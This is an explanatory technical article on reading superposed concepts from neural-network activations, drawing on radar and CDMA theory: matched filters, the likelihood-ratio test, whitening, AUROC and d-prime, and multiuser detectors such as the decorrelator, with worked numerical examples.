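# Matched filters and decorrelation for reading superposed representations in neural networks

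## What does it mean to read one concept from overlapping signals?

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector, h. A language model produces one such vector at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, examine these vectors to find out which properties of the input they represent. Such a property, for example "written in French" or "mentions a dog", is called a concept here and a feature in much of the literature. Detecting one concept requires computing a single number from h that is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. This is difficult because many other concepts contribute to the same entries of h.

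Engineers know this problem from radar, where a receiver must detect a known pulse in noise, and from mobile telephony, where a base station must separate one phone's signal from many others sent at the same time in the same band. By the 1990s they had worked out which receivers do this best under which assumptions. Their results apply to neural networks to the extent that the same equation describes both problems.

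### The additive model

The usual assumption is that concepts add. Suppose a layer stores M concepts in n dimensions. Concept i has a strength x_i, which varies from input to input and is zero when the concept is absent. It also has a feature direction a_i, a vector of n numbers that stays the same for every input. Then

h = x_1 a_1 + x_2 a_2 + … + x_M a_M + z

where z is noise, or whatever the M concepts leave unexplained. By convention each a_i has length 1, so that x_i carries all the information about strength. Only k of the M strengths differ from zero on any one input, and k is usually much smaller than M. For trained networks the equation is a hypothesis, and at best an approximation.

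An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at right angles to one another. If M is larger than n, some directions must overlap, meaning that their inner product a_i·a_j is not zero. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly zero, it stored additional ones along overlapping directions, because two rarely active features seldom interfere with each other.

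Superposition requires concepts to be recoverable as well as overlapping, since a layer could pack directions so densely that no concept could be recovered. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) therefore adopts a definition given in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) with two conditions. Every concept in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover the strength of each to within a stated tolerance. A layer is in superposition in the full sense when it holds more than n such concepts. The definition depends on directions, not individual neurons. If two concepts at right angles, each on its own neuron, are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions still do not overlap.

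### The same equation in a mobile network

Code-division multiple access, or CDMA, is the scheme behind several generations of mobile phones. All phones in a cell use the same frequencies at the same time, and each has its own signature, a sequence of n short pulses called chips. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, set out the simplest version, in which the phones keep time with one another and the receiver has one antenna. Phone i multiplies each symbol b_i it wants to send by its signature s_i. The channel scales the result by a gain g_i, and the receiver records the sum over all phones:

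r = g_1 b_1 s_1 + g_2 b_2 s_2 + … + g_M b_M s_M + e

where e is noise. Write x_i for the product g_i b_i, a_i for s_i and z for e, and this is the equation for h. The signatures stay fixed from one symbol to the next while the coefficients change, just as feature directions stay fixed from one input to the next. Even the inactive concept has a counterpart: *Multiuser Detection by MAP Estimation with Sum-of-Absolute-Values Relaxation* (2015) treats a silent phone as one that sends the symbol zero.

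| Mobile network | Neural network layer | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| User | Concept | i, from 1 to M |
| Signature | Feature direction | a_i |
| Chips per signature | Dimensions of the activation vector | n |
| Symbol times channel gain | Strength of the concept on this input | x_i |
| Silent user | Inactive concept | x_i = 0 |
| Transmitted power, less the loss on the way | Activation strength, squared | x_i² |
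| Received signal | Activation vector | h |
| Receiver's filter for one user | Weights of a probe, or of one unit in an encoder | w_i |
| Receiver noise | Noise or unmodelled remainder | z |

Spreading a symbol over n chips cuts each phone's data rate to 1/n of what it would otherwise be, but it allows n orthogonal signatures, which a receiver can separate without interference. As *The Magic of Superposition* (2021) explains, operators also use non-orthogonal signatures, which serve more users and relax the timing requirements but let the users interfere with each other. Similarly, a neural network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, but the concepts then interfere.

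The table omits one large difference. Engineers design the signatures and can give them to the receiver in advance, but a network learns its feature directions during training, so anyone who wants to use them has to estimate them first.

### Signal, interference and noise

A linear readout takes the inner product of h with a vector of weights w_i. Putting the additive model in place of h splits the result into three parts:

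w_i·h = x_i (w_i·a_i) + [sum over all j ≠ i of x_j (w_i·a_j)] + w_i·z

The term with x_i is the signal, the sum over the other concepts is the interference, and the last term is the noise. Shi and colleagues give this identity for neural networks and call the interference "cross-talk". *Positive Operation Valued Measurement Based Multi-User Detection in DS-CDMA Systems* gives the same split for a CDMA receiver. Each interference term multiplies an overlap by the other concept's strength, so a small overlap does little harm until the other concept becomes very active. Radio engineers call this the near-far problem, because a phone near the mast can drown out a distant one.

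A made-up layer with two dimensions and three concepts shows the effect. Let "written in French" have the direction a_1 = (1, 0), "mentions a dog" a_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and "about music" a_3 = (−0.6, 0.8). To keep the arithmetic short, let the noise be z = (0.1, −0.1) every time. The obvious readout vector for French is its own direction, w_1 = a_1, which gives the following.

| Text | Strengths x_1, x_2, x_3 | h | Signal | Interference | Noise | Readout |
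|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, plain | 1, 0, 0 | (1.1, −0.1) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| French, about music | 1, 0, 1 | (0.5, 0.7) | 1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| English, full of dogs | 0, 2, 0 | (1.3, 1.5) | 0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| English, plain | 0, 0, 0 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The English text about dogs gets the highest score for French, and music cuts a French text's score by more than half.

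The readout vector need not equal the feature direction. With w_1 = (1, −0.75), the signal keeps its size, the inner product with the dog direction becomes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the dog text's score falls from 1.3 to 0.175. But the inner product with the music direction goes from −0.6 to −1.2, and the French text about music now scores −0.025. In radio engineering, a readout orthogonal to every signal but its own is called a decorrelator. None exists here, because the only vector in the plane orthogonal to both a_2 and a_3 is zero.

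Interference can also help when two concepts tend to occur together, as "Christmas" and "December" do, because a positive overlap between their directions adds to the signal. Prieto and colleagues find that toy networks sometimes learn directions that overlap in this way.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Training a linear probe is one of two common ways interpretability researchers obtain readout vectors. A linear probe is a linear classifier for one concept named in advance. To build one, a researcher collects activation vectors from inputs with and without the concept, labels them, and fits the weights w_i and a constant so that the score w_i·h separates the two groups. Probes take little extra compute to run as monitors. Those in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reuse activations that Llama-3.3-70B already computes to answer its users.

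A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. Its encoder turns h into a long list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each latent. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active latents, in the hope that each latent will represent one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The encoder's weights for a latent are a readout vector w_i, and the decoder's direction for it is an estimate of a_i. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the two are less alike when a latent's direction lies close to others, as one would expect if the encoder has to reduce interference from those directions.

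### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

In signal detection theory, a monitor turns a readout's score into a decision by reporting the concept whenever the score exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) applies this scheme to when language models act, counting a hit when a model acts and should, and a false alarm when it acts and should not. For a concept monitor, the hit rate is the share of inputs with the concept that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of inputs without it that do.

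In the example with w_1 = a_1, a readout with a threshold of 0.4 flags both French texts and the English one about dogs, for a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, it misses the French text about music and still flags the English one about dogs. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it. A perfect readout has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

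The two French and two English texts make four French-English pairs. The readout a_1 ranks two of the pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The readout (1, −0.75), which cancels the dogs signal, also scores 0.5. A compromise between them, (1, −0.25), ranks three pairs correctly and scores 0.75. No linear readout can do better on these texts, because the line segment between the two French activation vectors crosses the one between the two English vectors.

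Two scores can have equal AUROCs but differ in a way that matters in use. With (1, −0.75) and a threshold of 1, the alarm catches one of the two French texts and raises no false alarms. With a_1, no threshold catches any French text without also reporting the dogs. Another common measure, d-prime, is the gap between the average scores with and without the concept, divided by the standard deviation of the score.

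### Who has compared the two problems

Most work on superposition borrows its mathematics from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a vector with few nonzero entries from fewer measurements than it has entries. Elhage and colleagues call their subject "very closely related" to it. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) builds on sparse coding, a related theory. The survey by Shi and colleagues draws on both, and its search criteria explicitly exclude superposition coding in communications. Compressed sensing is suited to working out how wide a layer must be to recover all of its active concepts. Monitoring one concept is a narrower problem that concerns only the errors of a single readout, and radio engineers studied the same problem for a single user's signal.

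Hyperdimensional computing, which stores data structures as sums of long random vectors, provides an explicit comparison with CDMA. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) treats decoding these sums as the multiple-access problem in communications. It combines sparse decoding with interference cancellation, a radio technique that subtracts the signals already decoded. This raised the information recovered from 1.20 to 1.40 bits per dimension with small sets of vectors, and from 0.60 to 1.26 with larger ones. However, the decoder is given every vector in advance, as a base station is, and interpretability researchers don't have that information.

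Only a little recent work connects matched filters to neural networks. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, starts from the additive model and decodes each concept by taking the inner product of h with its feature direction, calling this a "single-step matched-filter projection". The term "matched filter" comes from radar engineering and means a readout that uses the signal's own shape, as a_1 did above. Apart from that phrase, Vompa frames the problem as compressed sensing. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, draw an explicit analogy with communication theory and use it to build a "Matched Filter SAE", which they test on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 or more latents. Madhow has worked in both fields, and Karakasis and Saad credit one of the classical CDMA receivers to Madhow and Honig. A matched filter is optimal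 only when the noise is white, meaning uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, so the new SAE passes the activations through a learned linear map before applying the filter.

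## What is the best linear detector for one known signal in noise?

The simplest case of the additive model has one concept and no interference. Write s for what the concept adds to the activation vector when it is present, so that s = x_i a_i, and suppose that the detector's designer knows both the direction and the strength. The detector then has to decide between two accounts of the vector it receives:

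concept absent: h = z

concept present: h = s + z

The same problem arises in radar, where s is the echo of a known pulse. If the noise is white and Gaussian, no detector, linear or nonlinear, performs better than the matched filter, which compares the inner product of h and s with a threshold. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the best readout uses different weights, and the plain matched filter can detect the signal much less reliably.

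### Origins in wartime radar

In 1943 Dwight North, an engineer at RCA Laboratories, wrote a report on the weakest radar echo that can be detected in noise. The report, *An Analysis of the factors which determine signal/noise discrimination in pulsed-carrier systems* (reprinted in a journal as North, 1963), expressed that limit in terms of the pulse's energy, its repetition rate and the receiver's design, and derived the best filter to place before the detector. Others derived the same filter at about the same time. *The ubiquitous matched filter* (2012) traces it to a 1946 paper by J.H. Van Vleck and David Middleton, which grew out of work Middleton had done in 1943.

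Military secrecy kept these groups from learning much from one another. G.L. Turin, who worked on matched filters at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in the early 1950s, published a tutorial on them in 1960, after the military had declassified much of the material. Turin (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, said the tutorial succeeded because it was the first survey in the open literature, and added: "Little of what I wrote about was original with me."

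By then Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, had recast the radar problem as one of making decisions under uncertainty. They asked how an observer should decide whether a voltage contains a signal, and what receiver would implement that method. Psychologists soon saw that a person trying to hear a faint tone faces the same decision. They adapted the theory to human judgement, and it has since spread to memory research and radiology (Anderson, 2015, *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*).

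### The likelihood-ratio test

A detector divides all possible activation vectors into those it reports as containing the signal and those it does not. Many such divisions have the same false-alarm rate, and the natural choice among them is the one with the highest hit rate. Neyman and Pearson (1933) showed how to find it in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, ten years before North's report.

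Let p_0(h) be the probability density of h when the signal is absent and p_1(h) its density when the signal is present. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(h) = p_1(h) / p_0(h)

The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that, for any permitted false-alarm rate α, the best rule is to raise the alarm whenever Λ(h) exceeds a constant c, chosen so that the false-alarm rate equals α. No other rule with a false-alarm rate of α or less has a higher hit rate.

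To see why, suppose the false-alarm rate has a fixed limit. Adding a small patch of possible vectors to the alarm region raises the false-alarm rate in proportion to p_0 and the hit rate in proportion to p_1. The likelihood ratio is therefore the number of hits gained per added false alarm, so a designer should add the patches with the highest ratio first and stop when the false-alarm rate reaches the limit.

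The proof compares R, the region this rule picks, with R′, any other region within the false-alarm limit. R reaches that limit, so R′ has no more false alarms than R. Vectors in both regions contribute equally to each, so the comparison depends only on vectors in one region but not the other. Those only in R have a likelihood ratio above c, so they contribute at least c times as many hits as false alarms. Those only in R′ have a ratio of c or less, so they contribute at most c times as many hits as false alarms. The part only in R has at least as many false alarms as the part only in R′, and therefore at least as many hits, so R has at least as many hits overall.

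The lemma requires both densities to be fully known, but they can have any shape. It compares the likelihood-ratio test with every possible rule, including nonlinear ones.

### The matched filter from the likelihood ratio

To turn the lemma into a usable detector, suppose that the noise in each entry of h is Gaussian, independent of the noise in the other entries, and has mean zero and variance σ². Then p_0(h) is proportional to exp(−|h|²/2σ²), and p_1(h) is proportional to exp(−|h − s|²/2σ²) with the same constant in front. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

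ln Λ(h) = (|h|² − |h − s|²) / 2σ² = (s·h)/σ² − |s|²/2σ²

The terms in |h|² cancel, and the last term is the same for every input. Λ therefore depends on the activation vector h only through s·h, and it increases with s·h. Comparing the likelihood ratio with a threshold is then the same as comparing s·h with a corresponding threshold. The best readout vector is w = s or any positive multiple of it, such as the feature direction a_i.

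*Signal Detection*, a chapter of Oppenheim and Verghese's MIT lecture notes (2010), derives the detector this way for a pulse that arrives over time. The detector is called a "filter" because a filter whose impulse response is the pulse reversed in time outputs this inner product at the right moment. An activation vector arrives all at once, so the detector for a neural network is just the inner product.

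The score s·h has a mean of zero without the signal and |s|² with it, and in both cases its standard deviation is σ|s|. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

d-prime = |s| / σ

In white noise, the length of the signal vector is the only property of the signal that affects how easy it is to detect. Oppenheim and Verghese make the same point about a pulse, where energy matters and shape does not. In a layer with 2,304 neurons, the width of Gemma-2-2B, a concept that affects a single neuron is as easy to detect as one of the same length spread evenly over all of them, provided the readout uses every neuron. For the spread-out concept, each neuron alone gives only 1/48 of the available d-prime (48 is the square root of 2,304), so someone who looked at the neurons one at a time might well conclude that the layer does not represent the concept.

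Oppenheim and Verghese simulate a message of 10,000 bits in which a pulse stands for a one and no pulse stands for a zero. A receiver that samples the signal once per bit gets 48% of the bits wrong, barely better than guessing. The matched filter, which combines all the samples of each pulse, gets 38% wrong in the same noise.

The derivation assumed a known strength, but its result still holds when the strength x_i varies from input to input, as long as x_i is never negative. Neyman and Pearson's first example tests whether a population mean is a_0 or some higher value a_1, given n measurements with a known standard deviation. The best test compares the sample's average with a threshold, and for a given false-alarm rate that threshold does not depend on a_1. Averaging is matched filtering for a signal that raises every entry equally, so here too one filter with one threshold has the highest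 hit rate at every positive strength. If the mean could shift in either direction, no single test would be best for both.

It is harder to relax the assumption that the signal shifts the mean of h without changing its spread. In Neyman and Pearson's second example, the mean is known and the alternative is a larger standard deviation. The best test then sums the squared deviations from that mean, which no linear readout can do. Even a slightly different statistic misses noticeably more changes. With five measurements, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a doubled standard deviation, the best test misses the change 42% of the time, while a test based on the ordinary sample variance misses it 49% of the time.

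### The matched filter from the signal-to-noise ratio

The second derivation drops the Gaussian assumption but considers only linear readouts. For any readout vector w, the score is w·h = w·s + w·z. If the noise entries are uncorrelated and all have variance σ², the noise part w·z has variance σ²|w|². The signal-to-noise ratio compares the square of the signal part with that variance:

SNR = (w·s)² / (σ²|w|²)

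By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (w·s)² is at most |w|²|s|², with equality only if w is a multiple of s. The SNR therefore cannot exceed |s|²/σ², and the matched filter is the only linear readout that reaches this limit. Landy points out in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* that the SNR defined this way is d-prime squared. The two derivations therefore agree on both the filter and its performance.

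This derivation also shows how much d-prime falls when w points in the wrong direction. If w makes an angle θ with s, then d-prime = (|s|/σ) cos θ. An error of 20 degrees lowers d-prime by only 6%, so in white noise a rough estimate of a feature direction is good enough. The readout (1, −0.75), which cancelled the dog direction in the French example, lies 37 degrees from "written in French", so its d-prime would be a fifth lower than the matched filter's if noise were the only problem.

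The second derivation does not guarantee a low error rate. Oppenheim and Verghese warn that if the noise is white but not Gaussian, the matched filter still has the highest SNR but does not necessarily make the fewest errors. In an extreme example, h has a single entry, the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the signal adds 0.5. Then h is 1 or −1 without the signal and 1.5 or −0.5 with it. A rule that checks for the values 1.5 and −0.5 never makes a mistake. The only linear readout is h itself, which ranks −0.5 below 1. It therefore puts one in four pairs of signal and no-signal values in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

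Such noise can arise in a neural network. Another concept that is either fully on or fully off adds one of two values to a readout, and only the sum of many such contributions approaches a Gaussian. The case for the matched filter as the best of all detectors is therefore weakest when one or two strong concepts cause most of the noise.

### From d-prime to AUROC

For Gaussian scores with equal spread, d-prime determines the whole ROC curve and hence the area under it. The difference between a random positive example's score and a random negative one's is itself Gaussian, and the AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero. Its mean is the gap between the two means, and its variance is twice that of a single score, because the two examples are independent. Measured in standard deviations of the difference, the gap is d-prime divided by √2, so

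AUROC = Φ(d-prime / √2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Landy arrives at the same relation through an experiment that psychologists often prefer to yes-or-no questions. The subject receives two stimuli, one with the signal and one without, and has to pick the one with the signal. The share of correct answers from an ideal observer equals the area under the yes-or-no ROC curve, which Landy calls a "fairly unobvious fact".

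| d-prime | AUROC | Hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

Detectors with similar AUROCs near the top of the range can perform very differently in practice. An increase from 0.92 to 0.98, for example, doubles the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate are enough to estimate d-prime. Each rate gives the threshold's distance from the mean of one of the two bell curves, and together these distances give the separation between the means. In Landy's example, an observer scores 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 without. The hit rate of 0.783 puts the threshold 0.784 standard deviations below the signal mean, and the false-alarm rate of 0.35 puts it 0.385 above the no-signal mean. The sum, 1.17, is d-prime,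 which the formula converts to an AUROC of 0.80.

These conversions fail if the two sets of scores differ in spread, which happens when a concept's strength varies a lot between inputs. If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviations σ_0 and σ_1, the AUROC becomes Φ(gap/√(σ_0² + σ_1²)), and the ROC curve is lopsided. The conversions also fail if the scores are far from Gaussian. In the example with noise of +1 or −1, d-prime is 0.5 and the formula gives an AUROC of 0.64, but the true value is 0.75.

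### Correlated noise: whiten, then match

Noise in real receivers is seldom white, and we have no reason to expect the unmodelled part of an activation vector to be white either. Let S be the noise covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the noise variances of the n entries of h, and the entry in row i and column j is the average product of the noise in entries i and j. For white noise, S = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix.

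Engineers reduce this case to the one they have already solved. They look for a matrix W that turns the noise white, meaning that WSWᵀ = I, where ᵀ marks the transpose. The inverse square root of S will do. Multiplying the activation vector by W gives

Wh = Ws + Wz

in which the noise Wz has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The signal is now Ws, so the matched filter in the new coordinates is Ws too. Its score is (Ws)·(Wh) = sᵀWᵀWh, and because WᵀW = S⁻¹, the corresponding readout in the original coordinates is

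w = S⁻¹s

with

d-prime² = |Ws|² = sᵀS⁻¹s

Oppenheim and Verghese give the equivalent construction for a pulse in coloured (non-white) noise. Whitening loses no information because W is invertible, so the two earlier results carry over. S⁻¹s has the highest SNR of any linear readout whatever the noise distribution, and if the noise is Gaussian it is the best detector of any kind. The construction needs some noise in every direction, since otherwise S has no inverse. Any part of the signal along a noiseless direction could be detected with certainty.

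A two-dimensional example shows the effect of whitening. Let the signal be s = (1, 1), and let the noise be uncorrelated, with variance 4 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second. Whitening divides each entry by its noise standard deviation, which is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The signal becomes (0.5, 2), and the weights in the original coordinates are w = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4).

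| Readout | Weights | Gap between means | Standard deviation | d-prime | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Second entry alone | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Plain matched filter | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Whitened matched filter | (0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.93 |

The plain filter does worse than the second entry alone. The signal is equally strong in both entries, so the filter weights them equally and lets in all the noise of the first. The whitened filter gives the first entry one-sixteenth of the second's weight and gains slightly from including it. When the noise is uncorrelated, the squared d-primes of the separate entries add up, here 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, so an extra entry never makes detection worse under the best weighting.

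When noise is correlated across entries, the best filter can give weight to an entry that contains no signal. Let the signal be s = (1, 0), and let the noise have variance 1 in both entries with a correlation of 0.8. The plain filter gives the second entry zero weight and has a d-prime of 1. The whitened filter is proportional to (1, −0.8), which subtracts the part of the first entry's noise that can be predicted from the second. This cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36, raising d-prime to 1.67 and AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

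A large weight in an optimal readout is thus not evidence that the signal is present in that entry. The readout vector S⁻¹s can point well away from the feature direction s, and in this example the angle between them is 39 degrees. S⁻¹s is the vector to use for detecting a concept, but it doesn't show what the concept adds to the activations, which is s. All of this assumes that S is known. Estimating it from limited data introduces errors into the whitening.

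### Why the threshold depends on base rates and costs

How common the concept is and how much harm a mistake does affect only the choice of threshold, not the matched filter or its whitened version.

Let P_1 be the share of inputs that contain the concept and P_0 = 1 − P_1 the share that do not. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_fa the cost of a false alarm, each compared with the correct decision. By Bayes' rule, after seeing h, the odds that the concept is present are (P_1/P_0) × Λ(h). Raising the alarm is worthwhile if the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, and rearranging that condition gives

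Λ(h) > (P_0/P_1) × (C_fa/C_miss)

The left side depends on the activation vector and on nothing else that varies. The right side is a constant that does not involve the activation vector at all. For the whitened filter, taking logarithms turns the rule into

w·h > ½ d-prime² + ln(P_0/P_1) + ln(C_fa/C_miss)

Base rates and the relative importance of different errors change the threshold on the detector's score, but not how the detector ranks its inputs. Peterson and colleagues described this separation in 1954. A receiver that computes the likelihood ratio was optimal under each definition of an optimal observer then in use, and the observer chose a threshold to suit the permitted false-alarm rate, the prior probabilities and the relative importance of the errors.

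For the whitened filter in the example above, with its d-prime of 2.06, the best threshold moves a long way as these quantities change.

| Share of inputs with the concept | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold, in standard deviations above the no-signal mean | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.03 | 85% | 15% |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | −0.09 | 98% | 53% |
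| 1 in 100 | 1 | 3.26 | 12% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1.03 | 85% | 15% |

When the concept is rare and the two errors are equally bad, the best policy is to report the concept almost never, which misses 88% of the cases where it is present. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly offsets the rarity, and the best threshold is again the midpoint between the two means. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where bombs are very rare, which favors a high threshold, but missing one is a disaster, which favors a low one. In experiments, people usually move their threshold in the right direction, but less far than would be optimal.

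A designer who cannot quantify the base rate or the harm from each kind of error can instead fix the false-alarm rate, as Neyman and Pearson proposed. For a rate of 1%, the threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above the no-signal mean, and this filter then catches 40% of the cases where the signal is present, against 9% for the plain one. Someone must still decide that 1% is acceptable. Neyman and Pearson wrote that striking this balance "must be left to the investigator", and compared it to deciding whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one.

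## How do radio receivers separate many overlapping signals?

The whitened matched filter is the best linear readout for one known signal in noise of known covariance. In a busy mobile cell, however, most of the disturbance to one phone's signal comes from other phones, and the base station has their signatures. Multiuser detection is the branch of communications engineering that uses this extra information. It took shape in the 1980s, when engineers began to ask how much a receiver could improve on a plain matched filter. The receivers they devised differ in how much information they need about the other phones and in how well they work when one of those phones has a very strong signal.

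The additive model still applies, with signatures of length 1 and white noise of variance σ². Each phone sends a bit, +1 or −1 with equal probability, so x_i = ±√p_i, where p_i is the power the receiver gets from phone i. The receiver has to recover the sign of x_i, while a concept monitor has to distinguish zero from a positive strength. This difference changes the threshold but not the linear readouts below, provided that we use the variance of x_j as p_j and first subtract the average activation vector.

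The matrix A has the M signatures as its columns. The Gram matrix G = AᵀA has the inner product a_i·a_j in row i and column j, so its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries measure how much each pair of signatures overlaps.

### A bank of matched filters and the near-far problem

The simplest receiver applies each phone's own matched filter, y_i = a_i·h. For all phones together this gives

y = Aᵀh = Gx + Aᵀz

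Row i of this equation is the familiar split into signal, interference and noise, with the entries G_ij as the overlaps. Reading phone i this way requires its signature and no information about the others. Engineers judge a linear receiver by its signal-to-interference ratio, or SIR, which is the power of the wanted signal at the output divided by the combined power of interference and noise. For the matched filter,

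SIR_i = p_i / (σ² + [sum over all j ≠ i of G_ij² p_j])

For a signal of amplitude √p_i that is either present or absent, the SIR is the square of d-prime.

The M matched-filter outputs in y are sufficient to recover the transmitted symbols, as Tse and Hanly (1999) note in *Linear Multiuser Receivers*. The part of h outside the space spanned by the signatures is only noise, and because the noise is white, that part carries no information about the noise inside the space. The matched filter's weakness therefore lies in how its outputs are read, and a better receiver can start from the same filters and process y further.

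The near-far problem shows why further processing is worthwhile. Take two phones whose signatures have an inner product, or correlation, of 0.5. The weak phone arrives with amplitude 1 and the strong one with amplitude 4. Without any noise, the weak phone's matched filter outputs

y_1 = x_1 + 0.5 x_2 = ±1 ± 2

The four possible values are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and in each case the sign matches the strong phone's bit. The receiver therefore outputs the strong phone's bit for both phones. Since the two phones' bits differ half the time, it gets half of the weak phone's bits wrong.

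Reducing the receiver's noise from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.5 raises the error rate from 42% to 49%, because noise occasionally pushes the output back across zero to the correct side, and weaker noise does this less often. The SIR in the quieter case is 0.24, which would correspond to an error rate of only 31% if the interference were Gaussian. A single strong interferer with two possible values is far from Gaussian, so judging a receiver by its SIR can underestimate its error rate.

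Mobile operators dealt with this through power control, in which the base station signals each phone to raise or lower its transmit power until all the phones' signals arrive about equally strong. Madhow and Honig (1994), in *MMSE Interference Suppression for Direct-Sequence Spread-Spectrum CDMA*, describe this as the standard remedy in the CDMA proposals of the time and note that it requires a feedback channel from receiver to transmitter. The alternative is a receiver that can handle unequal powers.

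### The optimal joint detector

Verdú (1986), in *Minimum Probability of Error for Asynchronous Gaussian Multiple-Access Channels*, worked out the best receiver for all phones jointly. When the phones keep time with one another, the idea takes one line. In white Gaussian noise, the most likely combination of symbols is the one whose predicted signal Ax lies closest to h. Expanding the squared distance gives

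|h − Ax|² = |h|² − 2xᵀy + xᵀGx

and since |h|² is the same for every candidate, the detector chooses the x that maximises

2xᵀy − xᵀGx

The data enter only through y, the matched-filter outputs, and the signatures only through G.

In the near-far example, suppose the weak phone sends +1 and the strong one sends −1. Without noise, y = (−1, −3.5), and the four candidates have the following scores.

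| Weak phone's bit | Strong phone's bit | 2xᵀy − xᵀGx |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 13 |
| −1 | −1 | 9 |
| −1 | +1 | −39 |
| +1 | +1 | −51 |

The correct pair fits best, even though y_1 is negative. Its margin over the next-best pair is 4, the squared distance between a_1 and −a_1, and would be the same without the strong phone. Knowing the strong phone's amplitude and signature is enough to remove its effect on the weak one entirely, at least when noise is low. The near-far problem therefore comes from using the matched filter, not from overlap alone.

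This detector requires a lot of computation because each phone's bit doubles the number of candidates, so 20 phones have about a million and 40 have about a trillion. Verdú treated the harder case in which the phones are not synchronized, so each bit overlaps with two successive bits of every other phone and the receiver has to search for the best sequence of bits. The Viterbi algorithm discards sequences that cannot be the best, which keeps the computation per bit from growing with the length of the message, but it still takes on the order of 2^M operations per bit for M phones. The detector also needs every phone's signature and amplitude.

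The most likely combination of bits need not contain the most likely value of each bit. To minimize errors for one phone, a receiver has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations in which that phone sent +1 and compare the total with the one for −1. *Randomly Spread CDMA*, by Guo and Verdú, calls this the individually optimal detector. It also requires the noise level, and it takes no less computation than finding the most likely combination.

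### The decorrelator and noise enhancement

A linear receiver avoids the search. Since y = Gx + Aᵀz, multiplying by the inverse of G isolates every phone at once:

x̂ = G⁻¹y = x + G⁻¹Aᵀz

This is the decorrelator, which *Linear Multiuser Detectors for Synchronous Code-Division Multiple-Access Channels* (Lupas and Verdú, 1989) introduced and analysed. It removes the interference, leaving only noise. Once the inverse is available, the computation per bit grows in proportion to the number of phones. The decorrelator requires all the signatures, but not the amplitudes or the noise level.

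For two phones with correlation ρ, the weak phone's readout vector is

w_1 = (a_1 − ρ a_2) / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ is 0.5 and y is (−1, −3.5), so the estimate is (−1 + 1.75)/0.75 = 1, the value the weak phone sent. It would still be 1 if the strong phone had amplitude 400.

Removing the interference amplifies the noise, an effect engineers call noise enhancement. The vector a_1 − ρa_2 is orthogonal to a_2, but it is shorter than a_1, and its inner product with a_1 is only 1 − ρ². To restore the weak signal to its original size, the receiver has to divide its output by 1 − ρ², which also amplifies the noise. The noise variance in the estimate is then σ²/(1 − ρ²), and the weak phone's signal-to-noise ratio is 1 − ρ² times what it would have been alone.

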